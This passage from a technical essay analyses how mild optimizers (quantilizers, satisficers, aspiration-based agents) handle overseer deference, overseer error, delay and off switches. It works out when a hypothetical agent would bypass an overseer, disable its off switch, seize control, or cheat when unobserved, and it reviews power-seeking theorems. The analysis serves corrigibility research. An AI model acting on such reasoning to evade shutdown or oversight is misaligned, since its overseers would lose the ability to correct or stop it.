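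Quantilizing whole plans also makes Rob ask less often. Suppose Rob has two bookings, each like the first hotel problem, and the same base distribution as before, in which people ask Alice 2% of the time. If Rob quantilizes each choice, it still asks about each booking 20% of the time. If it samples plans for both bookings together, it asks about both 0.4% of the time and about exactly one 23% of the time, so it asks about each booking 12% of the time.

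With longer plans, the rate of asking falls towards the human rate. At q = 0.1, a quantilizer's total divergence from γ can't exceed 2.3 for the whole plan, so the more steps it plans together, the less it can diverge per step on average. If Rob plans a hundred bookings together, he can ask on at most about 6% of them, on average. The limit keeps him close to human behavior throughout a long plan, whether that behavior is good or bad for oversight.

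Ranking whole plans also soon becomes unworkable in practice, because the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of situations an agent may face.

### Limiting where the agent spends its time

One way around this is to limit how often the agent visits each state of the world, instead of how often it takes each action or follows each plan. The usual model is a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends on the current state and the agent's action. Here Z(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s, counting later times for less, and Z_γ(s) is the share of time people spend there.

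Suppose that each state carries a hidden penalty, which is never negative and costs people at most 1 on average. The worst case for the agent is that the whole penalty falls on the state that it visits most often relative to people. A penalty of 1/Z_γ(s) on that state costs people exactly 1 and costs the agent Z(s)/Z_γ(s). An agent that wants the best guarantee therefore maximizes

expected reward − η · max_s Z(s)/Z_γ(s),

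where η is the weight that the designer puts on the hidden penalty.

If an agent could choose its distribution over states freely, this would be ordinary quantilization. But an agent usually can't reach one state without passing through others, so there is no simple recipe such as "sample from the top tenth". An algorithm can still find a suitable policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. If the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, the policy needs to depend only on the current state.

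One of the states might be "running with Alice's approval switched off". If people spend a millionth of their time there and the highest ratio is 10, Rob spends at most one part in 100,000 of its time there. This is the same limit as for whole plans, but Rob doesn't have to rank any plans to get it. However, η only sets the size of a penalty on the ratio, so the agent can still accept a higher ratio if the reward is large enough. A designer who wants a firm limit can fix the highest ratio and let the agent maximize reward within it. The description of each state must also include everything relevant to the harm, including which steps Rob has already taken if the harm comes from a combination of steps.

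*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies sequences of choices in a different setting, where some states report a false reward. One example is a household robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. The paper's simplest quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at least δ, goes there and stays. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its average shortfall per step is at most about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1.

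Most tasks don't let an agent collect its reward by staying in one place, so the agent has to choose among policies. Everitt and colleagues explain why it shouldn't just sample from the policies with high rewards. Suppose one corrupt state has a very high reward and can be reached and left in many ways. The best-scoring policies might all get their reward from that state, so sampling among them would only vary the route.

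An off switch could have the same problem if disabling it led to high reward and there were many ways to do so. The severity depends on the base distribution. If Rob samples from human plans, the total probability of disabling the switch is only as high as the rate at which humans disable it, and the earlier limit still applies. If Rob samples from all possible policies with equal probability, a large number of ways to disable the switch gives disabling it a high base rate.

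Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to make the candidate policies depend on different states. The agent looks for separate sets of states, each of which supports one policy. A set of n states supports a policy if each state contributes at least δ/n to the policy's average reward. The agent then picks a state at random from all these sets and follows the policy that state supports. A policy that gets its reward from many states fails completely only if all of them are corrupt.

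The guarantee is weak if the agent has to travel between rewarding states. If it spends nine-tenths of its time travelling without reward, δ can't exceed 0.1, and the bound allows a shortfall of at least 0.9. Everitt and colleagues also say their general agent is for theoretical purposes only, because it needs an estimate of the value of every fixed policy.

They tested the simpler agent in a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and one, two or four good tiles worth 0.9 each. With one good tile, a standard learning algorithm went to the corrupt tile and earned an average true reward of about 0.01, while quantilizers earned between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on δ. With four good tiles, quantilizers earned between 0.67 and 0.77, though results varied a lot between runs. Quantilizing worked best when good options outnumbered corrupt ones, but the experiment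 did not include an overseer trying to stop the agent.

### Passing a target from step to step

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project hosted at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs agents to fulfil constraints, which it calls *aspirations*, instead of maximizing anything. In the simplest case, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity *equal* a target, so it can't maximize that quantity as a satisficer with only a minimum target can.

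*Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* explains how an agent can keep to such a target over many steps. The agent first works out the lowest and highest totals it could expect from each state and each action. Then, at every step, it does the following:

- It gives each action a target, which is the current target if that lies within the action's range and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
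- It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one and another whose target is no lower.
- It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target.
- Once it sees the result, it sets a new target at the same relative position within the range of the new state.

The post's example is a household robot that shops for apples. At the market it can buy three apples or six. It can walk there, which always works, take a bus that gets there in time with probability 2/3, or stay at home. Suppose its target is 2.5 apples and it takes the bus. The expected number of apples then ranges from 2 to 4, and 2.5 is a quarter of the way up that range. If the robot reaches the market, its new target is 3.75, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. If the bus fails, the new target is 0. The expected value of the new target is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, the same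 as the original target.

Suppose Alice takes the place of the bus. The robot asks her whether it may go to the market, and she says yes two times out of three. When she refuses, its target drops to zero, so it has no shortfall to make up and no reason to resist. But it has allowed for her refusals in advance by aiming for more apples whenever she agrees.

| How often Alice agrees | Range if the robot asks | Target after she agrees |
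|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2 to 4 | 3.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 to 3 | 5 |
| 1/3 | 1 to 2 | 6, but the robot must sometimes go without asking |

If the robot foresees that Alice will refuse more often, it buys more apples on the days when she agrees, so her refusals can't reduce the average number it buys. In the last row, the robot can't average 2.5 apples by always asking, so it might ask half the time and buy without asking the other half. If she agrees two-thirds of the time but the target is 5, the robot always buys without asking. An overseer who wants this robot to defer has to set a target that it can reach while she keeps her veto.

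Unexpected refusals do reduce the total, because the algorithm's guarantee depends on a correct model of the world. If the robot expects her to agree two-thirds of the time but she agrees only half the time, it buys 1.875 apples on average.

In the post's example, a shopping trip also ends if someone in the household calls the robot. The robot doesn't carry its unmet target over to the next trip, but the household might. The household sets each week's target at 21 apples plus any needed to restore a reserve of 5. If Alice calls the robot home empty-handed in a week that began with 5 apples in stock, the household will eat those, and the next target will be 26 instead of 21.

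So far Alice's refusals have carried no information. In the hotel problem they do, and the results are stranger. Suppose Rob's quantity is the booking's value to Alice and its target is exactly 10. If Rob has to abide by a refusal, asking has a range from 0 to 18. Rob can meet the target by asking, doing nothing if she says no, and booking about 56% of the time if she says yes.

If Rob can book after a refusal, the range runs from −8 to 18, and 10 lies 69% of the way up. The algorithm aims for that same relative position in the range available after each answer, so Rob books 69% of the time after a yes and 31% after a no, which again averages 10. An agent that aims at an exact value of Alice's welfare may override her to avoid doing too well. Alice's veto has to be a separate constraint because aiming at the target doesn't ensure that Rob respects it.

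*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to add one. Its agents keep the expected totals of several quantities within a set of acceptable values, and one of these quantities can be the probability of an undesirable event. For example, a designer could require that Rob book against Alice's refusal at most one time in a thousand. The algorithm guarantees that the agent will meet the constraints if they are achievable together and the model of the world is correct. Rob would then stay within the limit because the designer wrote it, regardless of what he expects to learn from Alice.

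The same method helps Sally. Before the toss, her range runs from 8.5 to 9, and her target of 9 is at the top. If she wins, the algorithm sets her new target at 10, the top of her new range of 9 to 10, so she turns down the 9 without rewriting herself. With an initial target of 8.75, she would aim for 9.5 after winning and toss a coin to choose between the prizes.

Dima and colleagues also show that an agent can start as a satisficer and become less like a maximizer. At first it accepts any expected total from its threshold up to the highest possible value. But the algorithm may shrink this acceptable set from one step to the next, and the upper end can then fall below the highest value still possible. Armstrong expected satisficers to drift toward maximizing instead. The difference is that this algorithm fixes how the agent's later targets follow from its earlier ones, though it does not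 stop the agent from building a maximizer if that action meets the target.

An agent can usually meet an aspiration in many ways, and Dima and colleagues suggest using that freedom to make it safer. The agent might prefer actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or ones that don't put it in a position to cause great disorder. If its model of the world is imperfect, it might also favour actions that give it information, which could include asking Alice. They recommend against fully optimizing any of the safety criteria, and suggest choosing at random with a bias towards safer actions.

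Heitzig's later work returns to a form of maximization, with a different objective. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), the robot's reward at each moment measures how much power people have to achieve the many goals they might have, and the robot gets no reward for completing a task. It softly maximizes the discounted sum of this reward over time. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also builds its objective from each person's capability to attain possible goals, then combines these capabilities across people and over time.

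Such a robot could have a reason to defer that doesn't depend on learning what Alice wants. If her ability to stop it helps her achieve a wide range of goals, disabling the off switch would reduce the quantity the robot is trying to increase. The strength of this reason depends on how the robot models her. In the 2026 paper, people can respond to the effects of what the robot has already done, but not directly to the policy it is following. Alice could therefore react after the robot had ignored her once, but she couldn't act on knowing in advance that it would ignore her.

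## When the overseer errs or waiting is costly

Alice has mostly known what she wanted and answered free of charge. Real overseers misread proposals, and the last room may go while they think. Both are reasons for Rob not to ask. A mild agent often responds weakly to the reasons for asking, so one might hope that it responds just as weakly to the reasons against. This is roughly true of threshold satisficers with low thresholds and of very mild quantilizers, but false of the target-probability agent. (Figures without a named source are own calculations.)

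### An overseer who makes mistakes

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the booking is worth to her. In the first hotel problem, good bookings add 18 to the value of deferring if she approves all of them, and bad bookings subtract 8 if she approves all of those. Deferring is therefore worth

18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e.

Booking at once is still worth 10, so a maximizer stops deferring when e passes 8/26, or about 0.31. When Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41e and booking is worth 40, so it stops at an error rate of about 1.2%. In general, if G is the expected gain from good bookings and L the expected loss from bad ones, a maximizer defers as long as

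e < Δ/(G + L),

where Δ is the margin with a perfect overseer. This limit can't exceed one half, the rate at which Alice might as well toss a coin.

Her two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* gives each its own probability, and models an erring human as a rational player who sometimes has exactly the opposite utility function. Let a be the chance that Alice refuses a good booking and b the chance that she approves a bad one. Deferring is then worth 18(1 − a) − 8b, which beats booking at once when

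18a < 8(1 − b).

The left side is the value lost when she refuses good bookings, and the right side is the loss avoided when she refuses bad ones. If she never refuses a good booking, Rob should ask her even if she catches only one bad booking in a hundred. If she catches every bad booking but refuses more than 44% of the good ones, Rob should go ahead without her. So a maximizer can have a reason to bypass an overseer who is too strict, but not one who is merely too lenient.

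The paper's claim that five statistics settle the robot's choice needs a qualification. The five are the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the human's reliability in each case. They are enough only if her reliability doesn't also depend on *how* good or bad the action is. Suppose one Alice gets everything right except bookings worth between −10 and 10 to her, which she always gets wrong. Another Alice gets only the extremes wrong, refusing bookings worth more than 50 and approving those worth less than −30. Both wrongly refuse a sixth of good bookings and wrongly approve a quarter of bad ones, so all five statistics are the same. But deferring is worth 17 with the first Alice and 9 with the second, and a maximizer should ask only the first. (The formula gives 13 for both.)

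Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed a human more like the first Alice, whose chance of approving an action rises smoothly with its value, so that most of her mistakes are about close calls. That assumption is fairly optimistic, because an overseer who doesn't understand the proposal, or who lacks a fact the robot has, as in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, may well be wrong about the important cases too.

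### How much error a mild agent accepts

When Alice's error rate e is 0.35, deferring is worth 8.9 and booking is worth 10. A maximizer therefore books, but a satisficer with threshold τ = 8 accepts either option. If it picks between them at random, it defers half the time, as it did when Alice was perfect. It rules out deferring only when her error rate exceeds 38%.

A satisficer with a higher threshold tolerates fewer errors from Alice. τ = 15 is in the range where a satisficing Rob has to ask an Alice who never errs, but deferring is no longer good enough once her error rate reaches 12%. Booking isn't good enough either, so he has no acceptable option. A maximizer would keep asking her up to an error rate of 31%.

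Capping the agent's utility at 20 reduces its expected gains from good bookings from 18 to 10 but leaves its expected losses from bad ones at 8. On average, it therefore loses less than a maximizer would when Alice wrongly refuses a booking, and it benefits just as much when she correctly refuses one. It has reason to defer to her as long as her error rate is below about 44%.

Any chance that Alice wrongly refuses makes the target-probability agent prefer booking to asking, where before it was indifferent. With a target of 5, booking succeeds 55% of the time and asking succeeds 55% × (1 − e) of the time. Alice's correct refusals don't help the agent reach this target, so her mistakes can only lower its chance of success. If the target is zero or less, switching off always meets it, whereas an erring Alice may approve something that doesn't. This agent never strictly preferred to defer, and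 once Alice can make both kinds of mistake, it strictly prefers not to.

| Agent | Highest error rate at which it can defer, first hotel problem | The same when Rob is 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 31% | 1.2% |
| Capped-utility agent, c = 20 | 44% | 3% |
| Threshold satisficer, τ = 8 | 38% | 79% |
| Threshold satisficer, τ = 15 | 12% | 62% |
| Target-probability agent, t = 5 | 0% | 0% |

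Rob would be content to obey an Alice who was wrong 79% of the time, because the booking looks so good that even the few good bookings she lets through are enough to reach τ. We might be glad of this tolerance if we think Rob underestimates her, but if she really is that unreliable, his deferring leaves her about 32 units worse off per booking than if he had gone ahead.

A quantilizer responds to Alice's mistakes only when they change the order of its options. Suppose people in Rob's position book at once half the time, defer 40% of the time and do nothing 10% of the time. Deferring ranks first until Alice's error rate reaches 31%, then second until it reaches 69%, and then last. The earlier rule for how often a quantilizer defers gives these rates of deferral.

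| q | Error rate below 31% | From 31% to 69% | Above 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

For this base distribution, mildness weakens both sets of reasons, as hoped, as q approaches 1. At q = 0.8, Rob asks a good overseer less often than a maximizer would and a bad one more often. At q = 0.5, Rob defers a fifth less often than a maximizer when Alice is reliable, but no more often when she isn't, because booking alone then fills the top half of the distribution.

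A quantilizer could also be more tolerant of overseer error than a maximizer. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.8 could expect only 6.25 from choosing for itself, so it does better by handing the choice to Alice until her error rate passes 45%. But this requires Rob to compare asking with its own random draw. If asking is instead one of the options it ranks, Rob compares it with a certain booking worth 10, and asking drops to second place when Alice's error rate reaches 31%.

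### Paying to wait

If Alice again makes no errors but waiting reduces Rob's payoff by 2 units, the expected value of deferring falls from 40.5 to 38.5 when Rob is 90% sure that she wants the hotel. Booking is still worth 40, so a maximizer books. A satisficer with τ = 30 accepts either option, and would keep accepting deference until the reduction reached 10.5 units.

In the first hotel problem, both errors and delay reduce a maximizer's gain from deferring. If Alice errs with probability e and waiting lowers Rob's payoff by c, his gain from deferring is 8 − 26e − c. When Alice is wrong 20% of the time, Rob still gains by deferring if waiting lowers his payoff by less than 2.8. In the confident version, the gain is only 0.5 before accounting for errors or delay, so almost any delay eliminates it. This is a practical problem for Theorem 1, since a capable agent will often be confident and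 people are slow to respond.

Some delays do more harm when the booking is good. If there is a chance d that somebody else takes the room before Alice answers, deferring is worth 18(1 − d). Losing the room has the same effect as a wrongful refusal, so a maximizer stops asking at the same threshold, when d reaches 44%. The target-probability agent stops asking if d is above zero.

A satisficer's tolerance for delay depends on its tie-breaking rule. If Rob takes whichever acceptable option needs the least effort, a one-second delay is enough to make it always book without asking, however low τ is. A rule that favours asking has the opposite fault, since it keeps Alice answering questions she'd much rather avoid. Maximizers can have this fault too. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot that is very unsure what its human wants has a strong incentive to ask, but may be too inefficient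 to be much use to her.

### An agent that learns when to ask

In the off-switch game, Rob asks because it doesn't know what Alice wants. A designer can also put the reasons for and against asking directly into the reward. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a second decision to a fixed, already trained agent. At each step the agent either *plays*, taking the action it had already chosen, or *asks*. At the same time, the human either *trusts* or *oversees*. She can change the action or shut the system down only if the agent asks and she oversees.

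In the basic version, both players receive the same reward, which includes a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Neither player needs to be uncertain about the other's preferences. By trial and error, they learn when oversight is worth the penalty.

Overman and Bayati first tested this in a small grid where lava had appeared on the paths that the agent knew. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe step and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The simulated human knew where the lava was but not where the agent was going, and corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random. Even so, violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the pair ended up using oversight about 28% of the time.

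This overseer could be so unskilled because her wrongful interventions lose almost no reward. Apart from a penalty of 0.05 per step, the shared reward doesn't depend on whether the agent makes progress. Alice's wrongful refusals, by contrast, lose Rob up to 18. The paper does bound lost performance. If every correction loses at most ε of the original policy's value, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ here is the agent's discount factor. In the grid, γ is 0.99, so the bound is 100ε.

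With these numbers, and considering only a single step, a maximizer should ask whenever the risk of a violation is above 0.4%, since 0.4% of 50 is 0.2, the combined penalty for asking and overseeing. A satisficer with τ = −1 may play at a risk of up to 2% and must ask above that. Its threshold works much better here than in the hotel problem, where raising the stakes allowed it to stop asking. Here, doubling the penalty for a violation would make it ask at a risk of 1%, because this reward has only losses and τ therefore limits how much risk the agent may take without permission.

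This can still fail if the overseer is unreliable. If the human catches only half of the violations she is asked about, asking is worth less than −1 when the risk is above 3.2%, so the satisficer has no acceptable move in the most dangerous situations.

Overman and Bayati also prove that, under two conditions, an agent that gains by switching from asking to playing at some state can't make the human worse off by doing so. The first condition is that a single shared function captures how each player's value changes when that player alone changes policy. The second is that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. Both hold automatically when the two share a reward. But the guarantee covers only switches that benefit the agent, and a satisficer may make switches that don't. At a risk of 1%, switching from asking to playing lowers the shared reward from −0.2 to −0.5, and a satisficer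 with τ = −1 accepts both.

The second experiment is closer to Rob's job. Overman and Bayati built 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services to follow vague instructions. In one scenario, the assistant might give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. After training on 114 of the scenarios, the agent asked 99.4% of the time at risky steps and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. The "human" was another copy of the same 30-billion-parameter language model, trained alongside the agent. These rates therefore show that two models can learn to coordinate, but the experiment didn't test how the agent would cope with a tired person.

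A model like this could also supply a quantilizer's base distribution. At a risky step it plays only 0.6% of the time, so even if Rob ranked playing first, a 0.1-quantilizer would play at most 6% of the time. An agent that had come to rank playing above asking would therefore still keep part of the learned incentive to ask.

### Whether a contented agent would resist

An agent that chooses not to ask ignores its overseer once, but one that disables its off switch also takes away her later chances to intervene. Mild agents plausibly have little reason to disable the switch. If an agent already has nearly everything it wants, it gains little by escaping control and may lose a lot if the attempt fails.

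Suppose cooperation gives the agent a share s of the most it could ever get if people keep to the arrangement, and nothing if they don't. The agent believes with probability r that they will. Seizing control gives it everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. It should then try to seize control only if it thinks its chance of success is greater than r·s. If its share is 30% and it trusts people completely, it should try at any chance above 30%. If its share is 99% and it thinks people are 90% likely to keep to the arrangement, it should try only at a chance above about 89%.

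This reasoning underlies a proposal to *satiate* AI preferences that take few resources to satisfy. An agent trained on rewards might come to care about getting a high score for each task. Developers could give it a score close to the maximum whenever they haven't caught it undermining their control, and add a small bonus for good work. They would find out how much is enough by offering it a choice between a guaranteed reward and a gamble on getting more. A satiated agent has less reason to cheat, whereas punishing an agent each time it cheats for a higher score may only teach it to cheat when nobody is looking.

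The agent in this proposal resembles the capped-utility agent, since it can get close to the most it could ever want. A person or an AI whose goal has no upper limit can't be satisfied this way, because s stays near zero whatever they receive. A mixture of motives is worse. If most of an agent's wants are easy to satisfy and the rest are ambitious, satisfying the easy ones leaves the ambitious ones to determine what it does, although it then has more to lose if it is caught. A satiated agent might also work less hard, and an agent that badly overestimates its chance of success will try anyway.

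Alice's mistakes can also give Rob a motive to remove her veto. If Rob is paid only for completed tasks and she wrongly stops one in five, cooperation is worth at most 80% of the maximum. If Rob is paid in full when she stops a task, her mistakes no longer give it this motive. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* lists *indifference* among the known approaches to shutdown, meaning a utility function that gives the same value to the outcomes that a human's intervention chooses between. Paying Rob for stopped tasks has roughly the same effect.

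A modest goal doesn't by itself give an agent reason to defer. Suppose an agent wants exactly nine paperclips and thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off before it makes them. By the rule above, it should try to disable the switch if it is more than 95% sure of success. That is a high bar, but a very capable agent might meet it. A threshold satisficer that wants an expected eight paperclips is content with a 95% chance of making nine, so it has no need to resist. But it would also be content to disable the switch if it thought this had a 90% chance of working.

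### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a more general reason for doubting that mild agents will leave the off switch alone. A decision rule is *retargetable* if changing its goal can turn its choices from one set of outcomes to another. Under some conditions, a retargetable rule will favour a larger set of outcomes over a smaller one for most goals. An agent that has been switched off can bring about few outcomes, so the larger set usually requires it to stay on.

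In the paper's simplest example, Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in every possible order produces six goals. A maximizer survives under four of them. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 always survives under the two goals where death is worth 0. Under the other four, death and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it dies half the time. This satisficer is therefore never more likely to die than to survive. The paper's summary gives two-thirds as the share of goals favouring survival for every rule it tabulates, but by its own figures the satisficer's share is one-third, with the rest tied.

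Averaged over the six goals, both agents stay on two-thirds of the time. The goals assign the same utilities to the three outcomes in every possible order, so a rule that depends only on the utilities must pick each outcome equally often, and two of the three require staying on. An agent that tried to get the *lowest* utility would stay on just as often. If nine outcomes required staying on and one didn't, any such rule that always picked something would stay on 90% of the time on average.

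The formal version replaces the two fruits with a set of options that contains n copies of a smaller set, where a copy is the same set with some outcomes swapped. For each utility function, consider all the ways to reassign its values among the outcomes. At least n times as many of these reassignments make the rule favour the larger set as make it favour the smaller one. The proof for satisficing and quantilizing assumes that

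- the set of available options is finite, and the swaps leave it unchanged as a whole;
- the satisficer chooses uniformly among acceptable options;
- the quantilizer's base distribution is uniform.

A further theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the options.

These assumptions leave out the main ways a designer would try to make a mild agent safe. A tie-breaking rule that favours asking or shutting down and a base distribution drawn from people both depend on more than expected utility. Suppose γ gives switching off a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among nine ways of staying on. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then switches off at least 80% of the time under *every* goal, because the other nine options can make up at most a fifth of the top half it samples from.

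The paper accepts that its results apply only to retargetable decision rules, but argues that useful rules usually are retargetable. Its main illustration is the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A weak learning algorithm never finds its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward will make it leave. A better one can fetch either a key from the first room or a sword from further away, depending on which earns more reward. We want Rob to be retargetable in this way when it chooses hotels. The difficulty is keeping its treatment of the off switch fixed while everything else about its goal can change.

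### What a count of goals can tell us

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that theorems of this kind give little support to the claim that AI will disempower humanity. He mainly criticizes an earlier theorem about optimal agents, which the retargetability paper builds on. Some of his objections are that an agent could avoid shutdown without taking over the world. These matter less for Rob, since the question here is whether Rob would avoid shutdown.

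Thorstad's objection to the word "most" does matter. If the theorem is about an agent with a particular goal, what the agent would have done with its values reassigned is irrelevant, because it acts on the goal it has. If the theorem is about what designers might have built, it supports a prediction only if designers are about as likely to produce one reassignment as another, and nobody designs agents like that. Thorstad compares this to someone deciding whether to help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Under most reassignments of value to these acts, helping is not the best option, but this gives us no reason to fear that a halfway decent person will harm her.

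He also shows that the count depends on how we describe the outcomes. Replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more outcomes than the rest of the world, so by the same theorem most goals favour going there. If Rob had nine ways of staying on and a hundred ways of counting sheep, and chose by a rule based only on utilities, Rob would count sheep 92% of the time on average. One could reply that a sensible agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike. Thorstad agrees, but then we can't predict what the agent will do from the number of states, even when there is a single off state. If the agent would go to Dreamland, then adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make it harmless.

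The theorem still counts against the hope that an agent will leave its off switch alone merely because it satisfices or quantilizes. If we know nothing about how its goal relates to ours, mildness doesn't change the average. For an agent like Rob, whose goal is an estimate of what Alice wants, the reassignments are best understood as ways the estimate could be wrong. They are a poor guide to a careful designer's small mistakes, but a better one to training failures that have nothing to do with Alice.

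But an average over goals hides the fact that the satisficer is indifferent under four of the six Pac-Man goals, while the maximizer is never indifferent. A designer can use this difference by adding a rule that the agent chooses death whenever death is acceptable.

| Decision rule | Goals under which it favours survival | Ties | Goals under which it favours death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
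| Maximizer that breaks ties in favour of death | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Satisficer that picks at random | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisficer that breaks ties in favour of death | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The rule doesn't affect the maximizer, but it reverses the satisficer's tendency. If the agent's goal turns out to be wrong, a rule that accepts being switched off can take effect more often in an easily satisfied agent. Under the remaining two goals, being switched off isn't good enough for the satisficer, so it stays on whatever the rule.
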